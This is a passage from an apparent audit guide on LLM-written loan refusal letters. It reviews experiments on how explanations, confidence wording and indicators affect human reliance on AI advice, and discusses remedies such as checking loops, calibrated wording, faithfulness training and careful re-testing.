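Here $a$ is the share of recommendations that are right, $r_c$ is how often people follow the right ones, and $r_w$ is how often they follow the wrong ones. Suppose 70 percent of recommendations are right, and employees follow 80 percent of the right ones and 50 percent of the wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.56 + 0.15, or 71 percent. If a narrative raises those rates to 83 and 57 percent, accuracy is still 71 percent. An auditor who measured only accuracy would not notice that employees now rejected fewer wrong recommendations, so the experiment should record $r_c$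 and $r_w$ separately. The cases should be past loans, because the bank knows whether those borrowers repaid.

An audit should measure readers' confidence separately from their accuracy, since confidence can rise while accuracy falls. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that usually gave wrong answers. People were right 27 percent of the time without it and 9 percent with it.

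Applicants don't decide on loans, so they need a different task. The auditor could show people an invented refusal letter, then ask whether the bank would approve the same application with a 24-month term and how sure they are. The auditor can get the correct answer by rerunning the credit model with that term.

### Length and readers' confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how 301 people judged explanations by three models that are now old. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

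In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The table compares how well the readers' estimates and the models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure is AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

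The models' probabilities therefore held useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached readers through the explanations.

The other 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"). Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest version was a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Readers gave the highest estimates after long explanations, lower ones after short explanations, and the lowest after bare statements. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the two. Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied the stated confidence without regard to whether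 the answer was right.

The long explanations contained reasoning as well as extra words, so this result does not isolate the effect of padding. An auditor could isolate it by giving one group of readers the 120-word refusal letter and another group the 45-word version, since both contain the same information.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If readers respond to phrases like "I am not sure", a model could use them only when its internal confidence $p$ is low. Steyvers and colleagues tested this rule:

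$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{"not sure"} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{"sure"} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

With cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.8, for example, an answer with an internal confidence of 0.46 would begin "I am not sure".

The researchers simulated the rule using ratings they already had; nobody in the study received a set of explanations that followed it. Different people had seen the same question with different wordings, so the researchers kept the ratings where the wording happened to match the rule and discarded the rest, which would be about two-thirds. For all three models, readers' estimates in the remaining ratings were better calibrated and had a higher AUC than with the ordinary explanations.

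The simulation shows that readers adjust their confidence in the right direction, but it can't establish what would happen if they saw matched wording all the time. They might learn to rely on it more or stop noticing it.

The rule also did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They agreed with the model in 82 percent of responses. When they disagreed, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Doubting an answer is little help to someone who cannot find a better one, though an applicant who doubts a letter can at least ask the bank to check it.

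*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of matching stated confidence to accuracy, but with scores instead of phrases. The researchers gave 184 people logic puzzles and an AI's recommendations. Well-calibrated scores improved people's accuracy by 20 percent, while badly calibrated ones improved it by 2 percent, which could be chance. High scores led people to accept wrong recommendations, and low scores led them to reject right ones. So a bank that adds "we are confident" or "we are less sure" to its letters without checking these statements against results could make readers' judgements worse.

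### Confidence labels and source icons

The largest experiment found much smaller effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about a physics problem, house plant care, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was right in some versions and wrong in others. Most versions added an indicator, such as a "high confidence" label, a percentage or a row of source icons.

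Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, ratings averaged 3.77 when it was high and 3.62 when it was low. Ratings also averaged 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. The indicator was unrelated to correctness but changed ratings as much as correctness did, and there was no sign that its effect differed between right and wrong answers.

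The type of indicator accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in any rating. Its effect on trust disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right, which is unsurprising because someone who knows an answer is wrong no longer needs a label. Trust also fell more after a high-confidence indicator (0.57 points) than after a low-confidence one (0.41 points), averaged over right and wrong answers.

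Indicators may still be useful despite these small effects. Participants saw only one conversation, so they could not learn whether the labels were reliable, and they rated the chatbot instead of acting on its advice. They also could not open the sources, because the source icons were part of a picture.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. A letter that mentions "70 percent" should state that this is the estimated chance of default.

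### More reliance without better decisions

Marusich and colleagues found that explanations made people follow GPT-4o more often without improving their accuracy. Their 320 participants judged whether people earned more than a certain income or whether students would pass a class. A quarter of them saw only GPT-4o's prediction and served as the control group that such a test needs. The others also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

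Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), and only the neutral explanation significantly increased reliance compared with showing the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive texts may have put people off. A bank therefore cannot assume that a neutral tone leaves its employees' judgement unaffected.

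Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, which would explain why accuracy did not improve. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the overall rise in reliance. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. Bank employees may wait years to find out, so they would have less chance to notice that they were following bad advice.

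Other experiments found that explanations helped when the advice was right and did harm when it was wrong. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73 percent of the time, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. At that rate, explanations would reduce overall accuracy only if they lowered accuracy by more than 17 points in the cases the AI got wrong. Average accuracy can therefore rise while the people in those cases are worse off. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) had found the same pattern with older systems, on beer reviews and questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

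iStart's news report *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes the case closest to the bank's, an experiment in which evaluators screened real entries to a social impact competition. Recommendations alone improved the evaluators' decisions, but recommendations with narratives did not, even though the evaluators followed them more often.

### When models stand in for readers

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,730 judgements on whether explanation narratives are useful. The narratives used SHAP values to explain forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the narratives and made all the judgements, with no human participants.

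One of the five tests used a placebo explanation, a narrative written for a different week. The models had to estimate the size of the forecast's error and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

| What the models saw besides the data | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No narrative | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The correct narrative | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| A narrative about another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

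Accuracy did not differ significantly. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence regardless of its content. The evidence is mixed, because the placebo's effect was borderline (p = 0.051) and, in another test, even the correct narrative did not significantly raise confidence when the models already had the SHAP values and accuracy statistics.

The result was clearest for forecasts that the researchers had made unreliable by corrupting the data. The models identified 30 percent of these as unreliable when there was no narrative and 15 percent when there was one. For an auditor, this is a warning only about language-model judges. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger in people, but they did not test this.

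The placebo is still worth using in experiments with people. If a fluent narrative about the wrong applicant reassures employees as much as one about the right applicant, they are not using the narrative's content.

### A persuasion paradox that disappeared

Cohen and colleagues ran a larger experiment on visual puzzles with 100 students, 20 in each of five groups. One group worked unaided, and the others saw an AI's answer to each of ten puzzles. Six of the answers were right and four were wrong. Some students also saw an explanation by a language model, a heatmap, or the probability the AI gave each option. Error recovery, or how often people rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one, was 16.2 percent with the language model's explanations and 37.5 percent with the probabilities.

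The paper's first version, from April 2026, claimed to find a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations persuade people without helping them decide. A revision in August dropped that claim. It kept both percentages but reported a p-value of 0.055 for the differences in recovery between the groups. The November version states that the differences were not statistically significant.

A gap of 21 points looks too large to be chance, but it rests on few people. Each group saw 80 wrong answers in total (20 students with four each), so the percentages represent 13 and 30 recoveries. If all 80 responses were independent, a comparison of those two groups alone would give a p-value of about 0.002. But responses from the same person tend to be alike, which reduces the amount of independent evidence:

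$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses, $m$ is the number per person, and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's responses are, from 0 to 1. If $\rho$ were 0.3, the 80 responses would carry about as much information as 42 independent ones. The researchers also compared four groups, and the largest of several gaps between groups will often look impressive by chance.

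The result does not show that the explanations were harmless either, because an experiment with 20 people per group could easily have missed a real effect. The groups also saw answers from different models. The explanation group's came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probability group's from a specialised image model, whose mistakes may have been easier to spot. An auditor should show every group recommendations from the same system and treat people, not responses, as the units of analysis.

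### When readers can check the reasons

Cohen and colleagues found that explanations helped with verbal questions. They gave 80 other students ten LSAT logic questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, again six right and four wrong.

| What students saw | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
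| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations improved accuracy significantly, and only the group that saw them did better than ChatGPT-5's own 60 percent. The evidence on recovery is less certain because the paper gives the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which is probably a copying error. Even with the model's explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the mistakes.

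The two tasks plausibly gave different results because readers can compare a verbal argument with the text of a question, but have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. Cohen and colleagues caution that the models and explanations also differed between the tasks. The type of question cannot fully explain the results, because *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* also used LSAT questions and found that explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

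Evidence that readers can check also seems to help. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong ones. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people decided whether to accept an AI's verdict on a factual claim and could open two passages of evidence. Sun reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance in this study, and that people often used the passages to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) argues for judging an explanation by whether it helps people tell if the answer is correct, which is a stricter test than whether they can predict what the model will do.

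Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied readers who could not check the answer. They had five groups of 25 high school graduates judge eight answers by DeepSeek-R1 to difficult entrance exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. The acceptance rates in this table are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

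| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that people need arguments both for and against an answer to tell whether it is right. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because people who read the full reasoning made as many correct judgements as those who read both sides, although they accepted more wrong answers.

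The paper also states that explanations increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By this definition, however, false trust was highest without any explanation (47.3 percent), lower with one-sided arguments (43.9 percent) and lowest with both sides (40.9 percent). With groups of 25, all these differences could be due to chance. Presenting both sides is a promising format for a bank to test, but this experiment does not establish that it works.

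### Which errors an applicant could catch

The experiments' results differ mainly when the system is wrong. Explanations helped readers notice errors most when the question contained everything they needed to check the argument, or when they could open the evidence with one click. Explanations did not help people predict whether a student would pass a class, which reading could not settle. The medical students also did worse with explanations when the AI was wrong, even though they had some expertise.

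A loan refusal letter states facts about the applicant and describes how those facts affected the model's risk estimate. Applicants know whether the loan was for 48 months and whether the family home is rented, but they can't tell whether their credit history raised or lowered the estimate. An auditor can test which errors readers notice by giving volunteers an invented applicant's details and planting one error in each letter, either a false fact about the applicant or a SHAP value with its direction reversed. If readers catch the false facts but accept the reversed reasons, the bank cannot rely on applicants' complaints to reveal letters that misstate the model's reasons.

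## Correcting the faults and testing again

A bank can correct its letters by changing the prompt, checking the letters before it sends them, changing how it presents them to readers, or changing how the model that writes them is trained. Each remedy helps with some faults but can make others worse, so the auditor has to repeat every measurement afterwards.

### Changing the prompt and the format

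A length limit is the simplest remedy for padding. It should allow more words for letters with more reasons, because a fixed limit can cause a reason or a warning to be left out. Very short letters can also be hard to read. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 systems that turn SHAP values into narratives about a person's risk of diabetes or stroke. Its version of Explingo wrote narratives that averaged only 38 words, but a readability formula rated them harder to read than those of 11 other systems, probably because each sentence covered several features.

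The prompt can also ask the model to fill in a form, with one field for each reason. This helps with omissions and inconsistency, because software can compare each field with the SHAP table. But headings can mislead, as in an example from Musicco and colleagues, where a narrative for a patient listed all the main features under "Why the model said that", although two of them had lowered the estimated risk. Similarly, a form with the single heading "Reasons for refusal" could present an applicant's favourable credit history as a reason for refusal, so it should have separate fields for factors that counted for and against the applicant. The model should also be allowed to leave a field empty. Otherwise it may invent a reason, as some models did for students whose main features all pointed towards passing.

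The bank can use a template for content that the law requires. Software adds the fixed text after the model has finished, so the model cannot reword it and the text does not count toward the word limit. The experts' ratings in Feustel and colleagues' study suggest that templates suit facts that have to be exact.

Changing the prompt is a weaker remedy for unequal treatment. Leaving out protected attributes removed only some of the differences between groups, and telling the model to be fair removed hardly any.

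### Checking letters before sending them

A more thorough remedy compares each letter with the SHAP table and has the model rewrite it if the two disagree. He and Martens built such a checking loop from several language-model roles:

1. A narrator writes the narrative.
2. An evaluator reads it and records the rank, direction and value given for each feature.
3. A simple rule compares this record with the SHAP table and lists the errors.
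4. The narrator rewrites the narrative. The loop repeats until the rule finds no errors or the rounds run out.

If a letter presented a favourable credit history as a reason for refusal, the rule would report an error in that feature's direction. Some versions of the loop add a critic, which gives instructions for correcting each error. Others also add a role that suggests ways to make the text flow better.

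He and Martens tested the loop on 100 narratives from five datasets, including the German loan data. They chose the worst of four sets written by an older model, and 31 of the narratives in that set contained an error. The table shows how many still had an error after two rewrites.

| Model | Error list only | With critic | With critic and advice on flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
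| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 28 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could correct most errors when given a list that named only the feature and the type of error, while the other models did better with instructions. The best result was three errors in 100, which is compatible with a true error rate of about 1 to 8 percent.

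Advice on flow undid most of the benefit. It sometimes grouped similar features, which changed their order, or reversed a feature's direction to fit common sense. Without that advice, the loop corrected most errors in direction. For example, one original narrative said that a lack of family support hurt a student's chances when the SHAP value showed the opposite.

These counts depend on the evaluator, which guides the rewriting and also measures its success. It sometimes reported errors in faithful narratives, and He and Martens did not check systematically for errors it had missed. Their scoring also treats a missing value as correct, so a model could pass by replacing "48 months" with "a long time". Having five models vote on what each narrative stated cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's remaining errors from three to one, but raised DeepSeek's from five to nine in the version with a critic. Most models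 improved little after the second round, and narratives covering eight features were less accurate than those covering four.

The loop does not check hedges, length, or the model's guesses about why a feature matters. A loop can also add padding. When Musicco and colleagues added a reviewer and rewriting to a plain prompt, the share of repeated three-word sequences rose from 0.238 to 0.362. The average length stayed at about 215 words, so an auditor who counted only words would have missed the added repetition.

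Their own system, which plans each narrative for a particular audience before writing it, produced much less repetition. But in its narratives for patients, factors that patients can change, such as body mass index, moved up an average of 0.62 places. A bank that did the same would give applicants more useful advice but a less accurate account of which factors had mattered most.

### Changing what readers see

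A bank can also try to keep its employees from relying too much or too little on the credit model's recommendations. Besides matching the wording to the model's confidence, it can adjust the explanation to how much each employee trusts the system.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI assistant's advice, answered again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of the assistant's correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

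In the adaptive version, people whose trust was below 5 saw an explanation supporting the advice, and people whose trust was above 8 saw reasons the advice might be wrong. Inappropriate reliance here means the rate of accepting wrong advice plus the rate of rejecting correct advice.

| When people saw an explanation | Fall in inappropriate reliance | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust, supporting explanation | 9–38% | 10–19% |
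| High trust, opposing explanation | 19–36% | 8–20% |

The paper's headline figures of 38 and 20 percent are the best results from two different experiments. They cover only moments of low or high trust when the person had initially disagreed with the assistant. Across all disagreements, the gains were smaller. Always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

The method also raised accuracy with a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 58.4 to 67.8 percent at moments of low or high trust. But people had to report their trust after every problem. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer it from past answers, the estimates from even the best approach had a correlation of only 0.51 with reported trust. The participants also got immediate feedback, unlike bank employees.

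Adaptive explanations could also create unequal treatment. If women trusted a system less than men did, they would see more arguments in its favour. A bank could not use the method to decide which applicants get reasons for a refusal, because applicants are entitled to reasons however much they trust the system.

Simpler measures often reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered LSAT questions and estimated how many beans were in a jar, before and after seeing GPT-4o's advice. Some people saw the advice with a reminder to verify it, some saw it with its uncertain words highlighted, and some saw the reasoning without the final answer. All three measures could reduce over-reliance, but only the reminder significantly improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT questions (p = 0.04, uncorrected for multiple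 tests). The reminder might lose its effect on employees who saw it every day.

Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance in cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. They divided the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, $r_c/r_w$. This ratio can improve while decisions get worse. Suppose employees follow 60 percent of right recommendations and 40 percent of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.5, and a warning lowers these rates to 30 and 15 percent, a ratio of 2. If there are two options and 70 percent of the recommendations are right, accuracy in these cases falls from 60 to 46.5 percent.

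### Training a model to mention what changed its answer

A self-explanation has no SHAP table to check against, so a checking loop cannot correct it in the same way. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues instead trained models to mention details that had changed their answers (*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). In one of their examples, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. It might answer "to be helpful", but change this to "to take credit" if the question states that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. A faithful explanation of the second answer would mention that word.

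The training has five steps:

1. Record the model's answer to a question.
2. Insert a word, or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and record whether the answer changes.
3. Have the model write 16 explanations of its answer to the altered question.
4. Give an explanation a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer, or leaves out one that did not. Otherwise give it 0.
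5. Adjust the model so that explanations with above-average rewards become more likely.

The questions came from two datasets, one about whether a sentence implies another and one about social situations. Cheah and colleagues balanced the data so that half of the insertions had changed the answer. Otherwise, a model could have earned high rewards by never mentioning the insertions.

They measured faithfulness by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. With balanced data, this is:

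$$\phi = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{2\sqrt{\bar{m}(1-\bar{m})}}$$

Here $m_1$ is the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention, $m_0$ is the same share for insertions with no influence, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of the two. A model that mentioned 80 percent of the influential insertions and 20 percent of the others would score 0.6.

For single inserted words, training raised the score from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B. For hints, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607. It gives the same two figures for models trained only to answer yes or no when asked whether a hint had changed their answer, so one pair may be a copying error. Models trained this way learned to recognise influential insertions but still rarely mentioned them in explanations.

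The improvement carried over to new datasets but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training only on inserted words. Training on hints did not improve its score on inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. So a bank that trains its model to mention writing style cannot assume the model will also mention an applicant's postcode.

The training also made explanations shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion, which could remove context that a reader needs. The measured gain may also overstate the improvement in disclosure. Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions were influential before training and did not update those labels, so the models' answers may have shifted to match them. And because software detected mentions by searching for the inserted word, a false denial such as "the word 'secretly' did not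 affect my answer" could count as a mention.

### Training calibrated wording

Training for calibrated wording needs a reward that depends on whether claims are correct. The Brier score could provide one. Suppose a model's wording conveys a probability $p$ for a claim whose true chance of being correct is $q$. The expected penalty is:

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

For a given claim, the penalty is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. If a claim has a 70 percent chance of being correct, wording that conveys 70 percent has a penalty of 0.21. The penalty rises to about 0.27 if the wording conveys 95 percent and to 0.30 if it conveys 40 percent, so the reward discourages both overconfidence and excessive hedging.

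The term $q(1-q)$ is small when a claim is almost certainly true, so a model can also lower its penalty by choosing such claims, for example "Several factors affected our decision." The reward therefore has to include a test of whether the stated reasons are specific. It also has to use people's readings of each phrase, not the model's stated percentages.

Removing a reward model's penalty for hedges might also help, though Fein and colleagues did not test this by training a language model.

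### What developers aim for

A bank that buys a model usually has to rely on the developer's training. OpenAI publishes its aims in a document called the Model Spec. The first version, released in 2024, listed "Express uncertainty" and "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among the default behaviours.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency means that models should be truthful about their knowledge, actions and uncertainty. This covers both faithful self-explanations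 and calibrated wording. The update also dropped much of the detailed style guidance, and the five values alone do not determine how long a refusal letter should be.

Current models do not fully meet these aims, as OpenAI acknowledged, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). The same report compares the Spec to the constitution, or written principles, that Anthropic uses to guide its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and criticises many of its new examples for having obvious answers that give little guidance on difficult cases. An auditor can use such documents to choose what to test, but can tell only from the letters whether a model meets the standard.

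### Repeating every measurement

A fix can improve the measure it targets and still make the letters worse. Suppose 200 refusal letters each discuss whether a shorter loan would be approved. Half of them state, "A 24-month term would be enough for approval." The other half begin the same sentence with "It is possible that". Readers think the plain claim is 95 percent likely to be true and the hedged claim 37 percent likely. The auditor reruns the credit model and finds that 95 of the 100 plain claims and 37 of the 100 hedged ones are correct, so the wording is perfectly calibrated.

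The plain letters have 44 words and the hedged letters have 48. The bank now sets a limit of 45 words, and the model meets it by deleting "It is possible that".

| Measure | Before the limit | After the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 46 words | 44 words |
| Correct claims | 66% | 66% |
| Average confidence conveyed | 66% | 95% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.29 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.5 |

Under the limit, 63 applicants who had read a cautious sentence would instead read a plain promise that a shorter loan would be approved, when it would be refused. Testing only length would miss this and make the limit look like a success.

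The damage could also be greater for one group than another. If women received half of the 200 letters but 70 of the 100 hedged ones, the calibration error after the change would be 0.41 for women and 0.17 for men. The bank could shorten the letters by removing a polite phrase instead, but would then have to test them again.

The retest should use new cases, because the bank may have adjusted its fix to suit the old ones. For each new case, the auditor should generate letters with and without the fix at about the same time. The auditor should also decide in advance how much worse any other measure may become. If the fix is a checking loop, a person or a model other than the loop's evaluator should do the final scoring. Otherwise, a better score may only show that the loop produces text its evaluator accepts.

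The scoring method must also stay the same in both tests. Musicco and colleagues measured how often Explingo's narratives gave the right direction for a feature. Software that searched for words such as "raises" and "lowers" gave a score of 0.075, and a language model reading the same narratives gave 0.999. An auditor who changed methods between tests could report a large improvement in letters that had not changed.

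### What the audit report must state

For somebody else to repeat the audit, the report has to include:

- the exact version of each model, the dates of the tests, and settings such as the temperature, token limit and reasoning mode
- the full prompts, templates and length limits, before and after each fix
- how the auditor chose the cases and names, and how many real pairs, placebo pairs and repeated runs there were
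- the standard of fairness, and the smallest difference that the auditor decided beforehand would matter
- the formula for each measure, including what happens when a letter omits something
- who or what scored the letters, with any judge's prompt, its agreement with people and its results on decoys
- every test, including those with no significant result, with signed differences, confidence intervals and the correction for multiple tests
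- the results for all four faults before and after each fix.

The rule for omissions can change a result considerably. Suppose a letter discusses four features but gives values for only two of them, one correct and one wrong. He and Martens' formula counts the two missing values as correct and gives an accuracy of 75 percent. Van den Bulck and colleagues' formula leaves them out and gives 50 percent. The auditor should also publish the letters so that others can apply a different formula to the same text. This is easier if the applicants are invented.
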